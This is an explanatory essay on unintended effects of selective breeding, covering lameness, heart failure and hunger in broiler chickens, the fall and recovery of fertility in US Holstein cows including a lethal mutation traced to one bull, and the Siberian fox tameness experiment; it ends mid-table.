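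### Lameness, heart failure and damaged muscle

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest survey of the harm, which looked at how broilers walk. Trained vets visited 176 British flocks a few days before slaughter and scored about 51,000 birds from 0 (walks normally) to 5 (cannot stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds scored 3 or worse, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Many birds that score 3 are probably in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* notes that lame broilers walk better after a painkiller and choose feed that contains one.

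These figures probably understate the problem. Farm workers had killed some of the lamest birds before the vets arrived, and two large companies declined to take part.

Fast growth also strains the heart. Large muscles need a lot of oxygen, so the heart pumps more blood through the lungs. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, explains that in some birds the blood vessels of the lungs can't carry the extra flow. Pressure rises, and the right side of the heart becomes overloaded. When it fails, fluid collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. This used to be a disease of high altitudes, where oxygen is scarce, but Rauw and colleagues write that since about 1980 it has also appeared in broilers at sea level. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* describes a comparison of two strains in which the one that gained more weight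 also had more deaths from ascites. But the 2026 review warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably leads to heart failure.

Breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern broiler's weight at five weeks old, compared with about 9% in a line unselected since the 1950s. Most of the muscle's growth after hatching comes from its fibres getting thicker, and the small blood vessels around them do not always keep pace. Poor blood supply is one suspected cause of woody breast, a defect that leaves the meat hard and pale.

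### Parent birds kept hungry

A broiler lives for about six weeks, but its parents must live long enough to breed. They carry the same genes for growth, and if they eat freely they become too heavy to breed well. Rauw and colleagues describe lower fertility in overweight hens and more defective eggs, with 17.1% defective in a line selected for high body weight and 2.4% in a line selected for low body weight. Farmers therefore ration the parents' feed. Eurogroup for Animals, a campaign group, describes the result as chronic hunger in its commentary *EFSA opinions on the welfare of laying hens and broilers*.

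Rationing is particularly hard on these birds because selection for growth has also increased their appetite. Most of the heritable variation in weight gain is associated with differences in how much the birds eat. Rauw and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers force-fed chickens from the high-weight and low-weight lines. They could get day-old low-weight chicks to take 150% more feed than the chicks chose to eat, but they could not overfeed high-weight chicks at all, apparently because these already ate until their guts were full. When researchers damaged a part of the brain that controls appetite, low-weight hens became obese, as expected. High-weight hens did not, which suggests that selection had already disabled the mechanism that makes a bird stop eating.

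Turkey breeders had a different problem with reproduction. Males became so heavy that they injured the females when mating, so breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight.

### What genes cause and what farms cause

Lameness has many causes, and its prevalence varies widely between farms. In four of the five companies that Knowles and colleagues surveyed, between 22.7% and 29.7% of birds scored 3 or worse on the vets' first visits, compared with 8.5% in the fifth.

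The researchers estimated how much a flock's average score changed with each of the farm's practices, holding the others constant. Nearly all the birds came from two international breeding companies, and flocks entirely from one company scored 0.24 points better than flocks entirely from the other. By the same estimates, a farmer could get about the same improvement by giving the birds three more hours of darkness a day or by slaughtering them five days earlier. To get it by giving the birds more space, the farmer would have to keep 18.5 kg less chicken on each square metre, when the average farm kept 31.3 kg. These are associations from a survey, so a farmer who made one of the changes might see a different effect.

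Knowles and colleagues think most of the practices that improve walking help by slowing growth, so their effect doesn't show that lameness is mostly a housing problem. Chickens eat little or nothing in the dark, so longer dark periods leave them less time to feed. Flocks also walked better when their feed pellets were dusty or broken, probably because the birds ate less, and when they had whole wheat, which they digest slowly. Genes determine how fast a bird can grow, and the farm determines how much of that growth takes place. No fixed share of lameness is therefore genetic, and a fast-growing breed given less feed might walk quite well.

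Some causes of lameness have less to do with growth. Flocks that had received extra antibiotics scored 0.17 points better, presumably because infection causes some lameness. Cages also worsen leg problems. *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* cites a 1980 study in which a deformity affected 20 to 60% of caged broilers, compared with 12 to 13% of those kept on the floor.

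Experiments that keep the environment constant show the genetic contribution more clearly. In a comparison that Rauw and colleagues cite, 9.7% of commercial broilers from 1991 had died by 42 days of age, compared with 2.2% of birds from a 1957 strain. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage at the top of the shin fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5% of the 1991 birds and 1.2% of the 1957 birds. The two strains did not have the same ancestors, so some of the difference may be older than the selection for growth. But breeders have also selected directly for and against the disorder, producing one line in which 98% of birds had it and another in which 5% did, compared with 30% in an unselected line.

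Comparisons of fast and slow breeds are less consistent about particular leg defects. In the trial reported in *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics*, slower-growing birds walked better and had straighter legs than fast-growing ones at nearly the same weight, but they had more abnormalities in the growth plates of their bones. A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (2026), found leg disorders in more than 10% of the birds that died or were put down on farms, with no significant difference between types of production. This is some evidence against a strong effect of breed, but a study of dead birds can't show how many living ones were lame. A breed can also lose more birds overall while the same share of its deaths involve leg disorders.

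### Why fast growth has these costs

Rauw and colleagues favour resource-allocation theory as the general explanation. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for one process is unavailable for others. If selection makes it use more for growth, it must either take in more or use less for something else.

Suppose a young chicken takes in 100 units of energy a day. It uses 45 to keep its body running and 35 to grow, leaving 20 for moving about, fighting infection and coping with cold or fright. Breeders then select for growth until the bird's descendants use 55 units to grow.

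| Units of energy a day | Before selection | After, if intake keeps up | After, if intake falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken in | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Running the body | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Growth | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| Left over | 20 | 20 | 10 |

If an infection uses 15 units, the bird can spare them in the first two cases but has to take 5 from something else in the third. On an ordinary day, the bird in the third case looks healthy, and a breeder who weighs it will see only that it has grown well. Rauw and colleagues expect traits left out of the breeding goal to decline first, because selection does not protect them.

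Broilers usually have all the feed they want, so the limit must be inside the bird. The force-feeding experiments suggest that the gut is one such limit, and ascites suggests that oxygen supply is another.

The theory does not predict which trait will suffer or by how much, though, and almost any decline in health would fit it. It also does not easily explain the results from two lines that Rauw and colleagues describe, one selected for high weight at six weeks and the other for needing little feed per gram of growth. Of the feed-efficient birds, 2.0% died, and 3% of the males had severe tibial dyschondroplasia, compared with 7.4% and 28% in the line selected for weight. One might expect the feed-efficient birds to be sicker, because they would have less energy to spare. Health seems to depend on how fast a bird grows as well as on how much energy it has left over.

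One reason is that different parts of the body grow at different rates. The Alberta researchers dissected birds of many sizes and fitted a curve to each organ. According to their curves for males of the 2005 strain, when the carcass triples in weight, the main breast muscle nearly quadruples and the heart grows to only 2.3 times its earlier weight. Hearts lagged behind in the older strains too, and the researchers could not show that the 2005 birds had smaller hearts for their size than the 1957 birds. If the hearts were no smaller for the birds' size, then breeders produced a bird that becomes very large within weeks and carries far more breast muscle, with a heart about as big as in any chicken of that size.

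The skeleton has a similar problem, because immature bones have to carry heavy muscle. A large breast also moves the bird's centre of gravity forward. In the Alberta photographs, the 1957 birds stand upright with their necks extended, while the 2005 birds stand with their legs wider apart.

### Whether breeders knew

Most of these problems are correlated responses to selection for growth. They may have surprised the first broiler breeders, who had little computing power and concentrated on traits that were valuable, heritable and easy to measure. As late as 1998, Rauw and colleagues wrote that selection in poultry had been "almost for one trait only", body weight at a given age.

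Breeders have known about the leg problems for decades. Aviagen's *Decades of Breeding for Welfare and Sustainability* (2023), a report by the company that breeds the Ross 308, lists freedom from leg defects among the company's breeding aims by the 1970s. In 1984 two researchers published genetic correlations between leg defects and body weight in three of the company's lines. The correlations were unfavourable but low, between 0 and 0.27. Anyone with those figures could have predicted that further selection for weight alone would tend to increase leg defects. The rationing of the parent birds' feed is also deliberate.

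The industry has accepted these problems largely because slower growth is expensive. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kg needs 27% more feed energy than a current broiler, which takes 34 or 35 days. Feed makes up about two thirds of the cost of producing chicken, so the extra feed would raise the cost by about 18%, not counting three more weeks of housing. Breeding for even faster growth would save much less. The same paper calculates that a broiler growing at its apparent biological limit would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than a current one and need 8% less feed energy.

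So the early harm to the birds was probably unforeseen, but producers knew about most of the later harm and chose to accept it.

### Breeding for better legs

Breeding companies reply that they have been correcting the problem for decades. After the 1984 study, Aviagen gave leg health more weight in its selection index, the weighted sum of traits used to rank birds. In *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, Kapell, Hill and colleagues (2012) examined records of nearly five million birds from the same three lines. The prevalence of deformities of the long leg bones fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Tibial dyschondroplasia, which the company began to record in 1990, fell by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year. The prevalence of crooked toes fell quickly for a decade and then stayed low.

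The genetic correlations with body weight were still unfavourable, between 0.09 and 0.37, but low enough for breeders to improve both. Walking ability is more strongly correlated with weight. In *Genetics of gait score in broilers*, Kapell, Duggan and colleagues (2025) estimate genetic correlations of 0.36 to 0.48 between heavy bodies and poor walking, but argue that breeders can still improve both. Their study measures how heritable walking ability is but does not report whether it has improved since Aviagen added it to the index in 2011.

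The 2012 results are good evidence that selection can reduce leg defects without giving up fast growth, but weaker evidence about the chickens that people eat, because the birds were purebred breeding stock on farms with strict hygiene and fresh bedding. Most of the researchers worked for Aviagen. The company kept no unselected line for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in feed, lighting and litter. To check for tibial dyschondroplasia, staff X-rayed only males that had already passed an inspection for visible leg defects. The recorded rate rose when they switched to a more accurate device in 2007, then fell again.

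Knowles and colleagues published their survey more than twenty years after Aviagen stepped up selection for leg health, and 27.6% of the birds still walked badly. Conditions may have improved since, but the Danish researchers were still citing that figure in 2026, which suggests that nobody has repeated the survey on the same scale.

Breeding for better legs would also not relieve the parent birds' hunger. Breeders can select heavy birds that walk well, but large appetites are a main reason broilers grow so fast, and a breed that grew as fast on much less food would need a different physiology. Many welfare scientists would therefore limit how fast the birds grow.

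### Regulators and courts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, took that position in February 2023. EFSA's *Welfare of broilers on farm* recommends that broilers grow by no more than 50 grams a day and that farmers keep them much less crowded. The growth limit falls between the rates for the Alberta birds of the 1978 and 2005 strains, which averaged about 32 and 74 grams a day over 56 days.

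Industry bodies responded the same day with a joint statement, *EFSA Scientific Opinion on broilers on farms* (2023). They said the European Commission had asked EFSA to consider only welfare, and that following EFSA's non-binding advice would destroy most of Europe's poultry sector. Their main complaint was about crowding. EFSA's figure was 11 kg of chicken per square metre, while existing exemptions let some farmers keep up to 42 kg.

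Some countries have started to act on their own. *Norway Leads Global Push Away from Fast-Growing Broiler Chickens* (2026), published in August by the trade site Poultrymed, described Norway as ahead of other countries. *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026), a November article in Restaurant Online by the head of a campaign group, reports that nine Danish political parties have pledged to work towards a ban on fast-growing breeds.

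Since 2007, paragraph 29 of England's farm animal regulations has let people keep animals for farming only if they can reasonably expect, based on the animals' genes or physical characteristics, to do so without harming their health or welfare. The Humane League UK, a campaign group, argued that the government had misread this rule when it allowed farmers to keep fast-growing chickens. The group lost in the High Court and again on appeal in December 2024.

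The appeal judges did not decide whether fast-growing chickens suffer because of their genes. The two sides disputed the science, and the judges said that they were in no position to settle it. But they did interpret the rule, and the Court of Appeal's *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), a summary for the press, sets out what they concluded:

- The rule concerns harm that comes from how people have bred the animal and that better conditions could not prevent. The right comparison is with animals of the same species that people have not bred in that way.
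- Minor or brief effects do not count, but the harm need not be obvious.
- Nobody may weigh the harm against higher productivity. If the breed fails the test, farmers may not keep it, however profitable it is.

Both sides claimed victory. The British Poultry Council welcomed the ruling as a sign of trust in the industry's expertise (*Conventional poultry production crucial to UK food security*, 2024). The Humane League told Farmers Weekly that it could now prosecute farmers privately (*Appeals judge throws out case against modern broiler rearing*). Conventional production supplies about three quarters of the British market, so a successful prosecution could affect most of the chicken on sale.

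The judges' test requires separating the effects of genes from those of conditions, which is difficult when the two work together. Longer nights make broilers less lame, and a farmer could say that a better environment is preventing the harm. A campaigner could answer that longer nights work by stopping the bird from growing as its breeders intended. The judges did not make clear who would be right.

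Bowles (2026), in *Bred to suffer*, describes a case that may soon test this point. Her law firm, acting for the Humane League, has complained to five local authorities about commercial broiler farms. She says that investigators found birds with signs of bone and heart disease, in some cases where they had no serious concerns about the housing. The firm has asked the authorities to collect growth curves, death counts, veterinary records and post-mortem results, and to decide whether any change in the birds' conditions could have kept them healthy.

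## Dairy cows: a side effect that breeders measured and reversed

Dairy breeders also harmed their animals by selecting for milk production, but they later changed what they selected for and appear to have undone much of the damage. The best-documented case is the Holstein, the black-and-white cow that supplies most American milk.

Between 1964 and 2004, the average US Holstein's annual milk yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that cows in 2004 also took about 30 days longer to conceive than those in 1964. This delay matters to farmers because a cow gives milk only after calving, and her yield falls over the following months.

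The University of Minnesota had kept two lines of Holsteins under the same conditions since 1964, selecting one for milk and breeding the other without selection. In the selected line, yield rose and fertility fell at about the national rates, while both stayed level in the unselected line. Changes in farming can't explain that difference, because both lines experienced them. The comparison is also better controlled than the ones between old and new meat chickens, whose strains had different ancestors.

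### How far fertility fell

The usual measure of a cow's fertility is days open, the number of days from calving to the next pregnancy. American breeders convert it into a pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle:

pregnancy rate = 21 / (days open − waiting period + 11)

The waiting period is the time after calving when the farmer chooses not to breed the cow. With a 60-day waiting period, a herd that averages 154 days open has a pregnancy rate of 20%, and one that averages 133 days has a rate of 25%. A bull's daughter pregnancy rate predicts how far his daughters' pregnancy rate will differ from the breed average. Each additional percentage point means about four fewer days open.

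Norman, Guinan and colleagues report in *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* that days open, the time from calving to conception, rose by 37 days in US Holsteins between 1960 and 2000, equivalent to a drop of about nine percentage points in pregnancy rate. They attribute around 75% of the rise to selection for milk, but VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, found that genetic trends explained only about 40%. The genetic contribution was therefore around 15 to 28 days.

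VanRaden and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between yield and days open, so genes for more milk tend to delay pregnancy. The heritability of days open was only about 4%, which makes the size of the decline look surprising. But cows vary so much in days open, with a standard deviation of about 75 days, that even a 4% share gives a genetic standard deviation of 15 days. The formula for a correlated response then gives a rough forecast. For milk, the heritability was 0.26 and the genetic correlation with days open was 0.38. At a selection intensity of 1, each generation of selection for milk adds

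1 × 0.51 × 0.2 × 0.38 × 75 = 2.9 days.

If a generation takes five years, forty years of selection would add about 23 days, which is within the range of the two estimates.

### Seventeen years from warning to selection

In 1986 the geneticist A. E. Freeman warned that successful selection for milk production might depress reproduction so much that breeders would have to select for reproduction too. He also asked whether reproductive physiologists would develop techniques that made such selection unnecessary. They developed new techniques, including ways to synchronise cows' cycles, but fertility continued to fall.

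The US Department of Agriculture published its first national fertility evaluations in February 2003, seventeen years after Freeman's warning. Farmers had been complaining for some time that cows were hard to get pregnant. *Daughter pregnancy rate evaluation of cow fertility* (VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues, 2002) explains that the department had recorded calving intervals for many years but had not routinely evaluated them because their heritability was so low. Judging a bull reliably on such a trait takes records from hundreds of daughters. The department also did not collect all insemination dates nationally until 2003.

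These were real obstacles, but at least thirteen other countries already evaluated cow fertility. The American database also covered 40 million calvings since 1960, which was enough to make up for fertility's low heritability. The delay seems to have come at least partly from a belief that fertility was a matter for farm management.

Breeders may meanwhile have slowed the decline in fertility indirectly. In 1994 they began selecting for productive life, the length of time a cow stays in the milking herd. Farmers often cull cows that fail to conceive, so bulls whose daughters stay in the herd longer tend to have more fertile daughters. The genetic trend in Holstein fertility became nearly flat after 1994, and VanRaden and colleagues think selection for productive life may be the reason.

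### Adding fertility to the index

Dairy breeders, like Aviagen, rank their animals by a selection index, or weighted sum of traits. Suppose a breeder values each extra kilogram of milk at $0.20 and each extra point of daughter pregnancy rate at $25. The bulls and weights here are invented:

| Bull | Milk, compared with average | Pregnancy rate, compared with average | Score on milk alone | Score with fertility |
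|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +900 kg | −3 points | $180 | $105 |
| B | +700 kg | +1 point | $140 | $165 |
| C | +400 kg | +3 points | $80 | $155 |

Bull A ranks first on milk alone, but last when the ranking includes fertility. Bull B then ranks first, although he is best at neither trait. This result depends on the weight given to fertility. If a point of pregnancy rate were worth less than $10, Bull A would rank first, and the breeder would still be choosing a bull that lowers fertility.

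The main American index is Net Merit, which estimates the profit a cow will bring over her lifetime. Fertility was added in August 2003 with 7% of the emphasis. The change was small overall, since *Changes to Evaluation System* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) gives a correlation of 0.98 between bulls' scores on the new and old versions. The weights below for 2000 to 2018 come from a table in Ag Proud (2018), and those for 2025 come from the semen company Alta Genetics (2026).

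| Share of emphasis in Net Merit | 2000 | 2003 | 2010 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and protein yield | 57% | 55% | 35% | 44% | 45% |
| Productive life | 14% | 11% | 22% | 12% | 13% |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | none | 7% | 11% | 7% | 2% |

Was 7% enough? One can estimate this by multiplying the emphasis on each trait by that trait's genetic correlation with fertility and adding up the results. For the 2003 index, using the correlations from VanRaden and colleagues, the sum is

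(−0.33 × 22) + (−0.32 × 33) + (0.59 × 11) + (0.30 × 9) + 7 = −1.6.

The terms are fat, protein, productive life, a low cell count in the milk (a sign of a healthy udder) and fertility itself. The same calculation gives −9.4 for the 2000 index, which also gave some weight to milk volume, and +15.6 for the 2010 index. It leaves out several smaller traits and assumes that breeders know each bull's genetic merit exactly, so only the sign and rough size of the results are informative. But it suggests that the 2003 revision did little more than stop the decline. The 2010 index could reverse the decline, largely because it gave more weight to productive life. With the 2018 weights the sum falls to about +1, but that index also included separate traits for conception and survival.

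### Faster selection from 2009

Breeders once had to wait for a young bull's daughters to be born, calve and breed again before they had much evidence about his genes for fertility. Genomic selection removes most of that wait. A laboratory reads tens of thousands of DNA markers from a calf, and a statistical model predicts the calf's merit from the records of other animals with the same markers. The first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009. Within a few years, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, most inseminations used bulls with no evaluated daughters.

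In *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) measured the effect over the first seven years. The average age of a bull's sire when the bull was born fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Yearly genetic gains in yield rose by 50 to 100%, and gains in traits with low heritability, including fertility, became three to four times as large. The genetic trend in fertility went from close to zero to strongly favourable.

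Holsteins on farms became easier to breed. Norman and colleagues report that 32% of first inseminations led to pregnancy in 2010 and 38% in 2020, while the number of inseminations per pregnancy fell from 2.5 to 2.0. The interval between calvings fell from 409 days to 397 for cows that first calved in 2019. These figures reflect both better genes and better management, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from selection.

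### A recovery that the official figures missed

The official genetic trend did not settle that because it became inaccurate. By the early 2020s it showed daughter pregnancy rate as flat or even falling, although breeders had been selecting for a higher rate for two decades. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which took over the national evaluations in 2013, began a review in 2024 and replaced the model in August 2026.

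One problem was that the old model used a waiting period of 50 days for every farmer, with some leeway up to 70, but many farmers now wait longer on purpose. The herd that waits 60 days and averages 133 days open has a pregnancy rate of 25%. If the farmer waits 80 days instead, the cows will average about 153 days open. A formula that still uses 60 days will give a rate of about 20%, even though the cows are as fertile as before.

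VanRaden and colleagues had expected such changes to be harmless, because the evaluation compares cows within the same herd and season. This comparison is fair only if farmers treat those cows alike. The 2002 report had already raised the concern that owners wait longer before breeding their best milkers, which would make high-yielding cows look less fertile than they are. The new model estimates a waiting period for each herd and year, with separate figures for first-time mothers and older cows.

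A second problem was that young bulls were rated too highly at first. A bull's most fertile daughters calve first, so his rating fell as the other daughters' records arrived. More than 55% of bulls had ratings that fell at every update between December 2023 and December 2024, according to CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026). The new model leaves out a daughter's records until she is 36 months old. This bias may also have inflated the ratings of the youngest bulls in the 2016 analysis by García-Ruiz and colleagues.

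The revised model raises the genetic trend in daughter pregnancy rate. CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026) reports that the average Holstein bull's rating rose by 1.22 points between April and August, and links the rise to the changes in the model. CDCB says the new trend "does not mean biology has suddenly improved".

The recovery in fertility is probably real, though its size is less certain. CDCB started the review partly because the old trend was not what it expected, which is a reason for some caution. But the corrections make sense on their own, the revised evaluations passed an international check, and farm records also show fertility improving.

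The estimated date of the reversal depends on the model used. If the trend turned favourable with genomic selection, the reversal came at least 23 years after Freeman's warning and close to half a century after the decline began.

### The lethal mutation that Chief passed on

Faster selection increases inbreeding because breeders rely heavily on a few outstanding bulls, whose descendants soon mate with each other. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. An inbred calf is more likely to inherit the same defective gene from both parents.

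A Holstein bull called Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, spread one such defect widely. He had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters, and about 14% of the breed's genes now come from him. He carried one defective copy of APAF1, a gene that embryos need to develop. The mutation cuts the gene's protein to less than half its length. An animal with one defective copy is healthy, but an embryo with two dies, usually between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy.

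*Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* repeats an estimate that the mutation caused 525,000 lost pregnancies worldwide over 35 years and cost the dairy industry $420 million. The estimate assumes that 4.5% of cattle are carriers, so the chance that a calf inherits the mutation from both parents is (0.045 ÷ 2)², or about 1 in 2,000. Among 30 million cows, that comes to about 15,000 losses a year, at about $800 each. The total may be too low, because more than 8% of US Holsteins were carriers in the 1980s and 1990s, which would roughly triple the rate of losses. But farmers try not to mate close relatives, which reduces the number of affected embryos.

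The same researchers estimate that Chief's genes for milk were worth about $30 billion, far more than the losses. That figure is the price of the extra milk compared with using an average bull. It does not subtract the cost of feed, and breeders without Chief would have used another good bull, so his real advantage was smaller. Even a tenth of $30 billion would be about seven times the estimated losses, so a breeder who knew about the mutation in the 1960s might well have used him anyway.

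Breeders could not detect the mutation from performance records. When an embryo died, the farmer saw only a cow that had lost her pregnancy, which happens for many reasons. Even when both parents were carriers, three out of four embryos survived.

Geneticists found the mutation in 2011 by searching the DNA of more than 78,000 Holsteins for stretches of chromosome that many animals had inherited from one parent but none had inherited from both. One such stretch was common enough that, given the matings recorded for 58,453 of the animals, about 23 should have had two copies, but none did. The researchers traced the stretch back to Chief, then compared his genome with those of three of his sons, two of them carriers, and found the defect in APAF1. Later tests of 246,773 Holsteins found 5,299 carriers but no living animals with two defective copies, although nearly thirty would have been expected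 if the mutation were harmless.

Breed associations and semen companies have officially reported carriers of this and similar defects since August 2011, according to *Bovine Exome Sequence Analysis and Targeted SNP Genotyping of Recessive Fertility Defects*. Breeders can still use an excellent carrier bull by mating him only with cows that don't carry the mutation. By 2015 the share of carriers had fallen to about 2%. At that level, random mating would give two defective copies to about 1 embryo in 10,000.

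This repair was relatively easy because the mutation was merely inherited along with Chief's good genes, and breeders can keep those genes without it. In Nordic Red cattle, by contrast, a single missing piece of DNA both kills embryos and raises the milk yield of carriers, so selection for milk keeps it common.

### What made repair possible

Breeders could correct the decline in fertility because they could measure it. Calving dates had been recorded in a national database for decades for other purposes, so geneticists could use them once they took the problem seriously. Chief's mutation went unnoticed for almost fifty years because no one had a measurement that would show it. The problems with the waiting period show that even a measured trait needs checking, since farmers' habits can change what the measurement means.

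The population could also recover, because the gene variants that favour fertility had become rarer without disappearing, and breeders could make them common again. Ma and colleagues estimate that forty years of selection changed about 40% of the Holstein genome, but they found no variant that selection had made universal. Going back to an earlier herd, as AI developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, would have meant giving up forty years of gains in milk production.

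Breeders also had time to correct the problem. Cows took a little longer to conceive each year, but they still conceived, and a breeder who chose the wrong bull could choose another the next year. Genomic selection then made correction much quicker. In *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle after several generations*, Cole and Null put the generation interval at 2.2 years, so about seven generations have passed since 2009.

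Farmers also had a strong reason to act, because they paid for infertile cows themselves. In the 2006 index, the agriculture department's cattle evaluation laboratory valued each point of daughter pregnancy rate at $21 of profit (AIPL, 2006). Chicken producers had no such incentive to slow their birds' growth, because lameness usually cost them less than slower growth would have.

The same incentive limits which problems breeders will correct through an index. CDCB's *Lifetime Merit Indexes* explains that adding a trait raises profit when the trait has both economic value and genetic variation. If a condition hurts cows without costing farmers anything, it gets no weight in a profit-based index, however accurately breeders can measure it.

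## Foxes and dogs selected for friendliness

Breeders selected the hens, broilers and cows for products they could sell. In Siberia, geneticists have been selecting foxes since 1959 for friendliness towards people. The foxes' tameness is well documented. Dog-like side effects, such as floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, are mostly rare, and nobody has shown what caused most of them. Popular accounts usually focus on these side effects, and say that they appeared within ten generations even though the geneticists selected only for tameness.

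### The breeding programme

Dmitry Belyaev, who directed the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, wanted to explain why domestic animals of different species resemble each other. Dogs, pigs, horses and cows often have white patches. Many domestic breeds have drooping ears or curled tails, and many domestic animals can breed at any time of year, unlike most wild animals at the same latitudes. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought they resulted from selection for tameness. Breeding calmer animals changes the hormones and brain chemistry behind fear, and he expected the genes that control those systems to affect the rest of an animal's development too.

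He tested the idea on the silver fox, a dark form of the red fox that farmers raise for its fur. Lyudmila Trut worked with him and led the experiment after his death in 1985. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first forty years. The founders were 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. They were already calmer than wild foxes, because farmers had been breeding foxes in cages since the early 1900s.

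Pups took their first test at one month old. An experimenter offered the pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead. Staff repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. At sexual maturity, a month or so later, they put each fox in a class:

- Class III foxes ran away, or bit when someone stroked or handled them.
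- Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at the experimenter.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do. The staff added this class in the sixth generation.

Selection was strict. In the years before Trut's article, no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females bred.

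Handling can also make a fox tame, so the staff did not train the animals. Most spent their lives in cages and had only brief, timed contact with people. In the early 1960s the researchers also moved newborn pups and transplanted embryos between mothers, so that some foxes were raised by mothers who reacted to people differently from their biological mothers. From these experiments and crosses, they estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter.

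For comparison, the institute keeps farm foxes that nobody has selected for behaviour, and since the late 1960s it has bred a third line for aggression towards people. All three lines descend from farm foxes and live on the institute's farm, so feed and housing are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

### How fast tameness rose

By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the elite class. By the twentieth, the share was 35%, and by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, it was 70 to 80%. Elite foxes sought out people before they were a month old. Pups in a group snarled at each other over a handler's attention. Several foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all of them came back.

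This speed is unsurprising given the breeder's equation. Breeding from the top 5% of males gives a selection intensity of 2.06, and breeding from the top 20% of females gives 1.40, for an average of 1.73. Multiplying by a heritability of 0.35 gives an expected gain of 0.6 standard deviations a generation, or about six in ten generations. This is probably too high, since the heritability estimate may include genetic effects that parents don't reliably pass on, and selection may have been weaker in the early years. But even at half that rate, the average fox after ten generations would be tamer than over 99% of the founders. The experiment could produce this change through new combinations of genes the founders already carried, without new mutations.

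Selection also changed when fear develops. Unselected fox pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, and tame pups at nine weeks or later. Tame pups also respond to sounds two days earlier and open their eyes a day earlier. They therefore have longer to get used to people before they become wary, much as dog puppies do.

The foxes' stress hormones fell as well. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting blood level of corticosteroids was slightly more than half that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Their brains also contained more serotonin, which is thought to inhibit aggression. The breeders did not select for these changes directly, so strictly speaking they are correlated responses. But a less reactive stress system is probably part of what makes a fox tame, so it would be odd to count it as an unwanted side effect.

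Anna Kukekova, a geneticist at the University of Illinois, and her group looked for the genes responsible by comparing DNA from ten foxes in each of the three lines. They found 103 regions of the genome that were unusually different between lines or unusually uniform within one. One region contains SorCS1, a gene that helps brain cells move receptors to and from their connections. The most common version in tame foxes had a frequency of 61% in that line, and none of the aggressive foxes in the sample carried it.

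To see what that version does, the researchers crossed tame foxes with aggressive ones and tested the grandchildren. The Carl R. Woese Institute for Genomic Biology describes a standard four-minute test in which a handler spends one minute standing near the cage, one holding the door open, one reaching towards the fox, and one standing there after shutting the door. The tamest foxes keep begging for attention in the last minute. Grandchildren with two copies of the tame version scored higher on this kind of persistence than those with two copies of a version common in aggressive foxes. But the region explained less than 3% of the variation in that behaviour, and Kukekova warns against attributing tameness to a single gene.

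About two thirds of the genomic regions that most clearly separated the tame and aggressive foxes still varied within both lines after decades of selection. As with fertility in Holsteins, breeders who changed their minds about what to select for would have plenty of genetic variation to work with.

Belyaev's method produced the behaviour he selected for, at least in the conditions where the staff tested it. There is less evidence from outside the farm. Trut and others raised a few pups at home or in the laboratory and found them good-tempered, as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats. Kukekova calls the foxes domesticated but says they are not pets.

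### White patches, floppy ears and curled tails

The first new physical traits appeared in the eighth to tenth generations. Some foxes had patches of fur without pigment, including a white star on the face, and others later had floppy ears or rolled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, Trut's group also noticed shorter tails and legs, underbites and overbites. Trut wrote that these traits were still fairly rare, with most found in anywhere from a few foxes per ten thousand to a few per hundred.

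In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues collected the published frequencies and checked which traits Canadian fur farmers had seen in their foxes before Belyaev began.

| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | Seen earlier in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
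| Ears still floppy after three weeks of age | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

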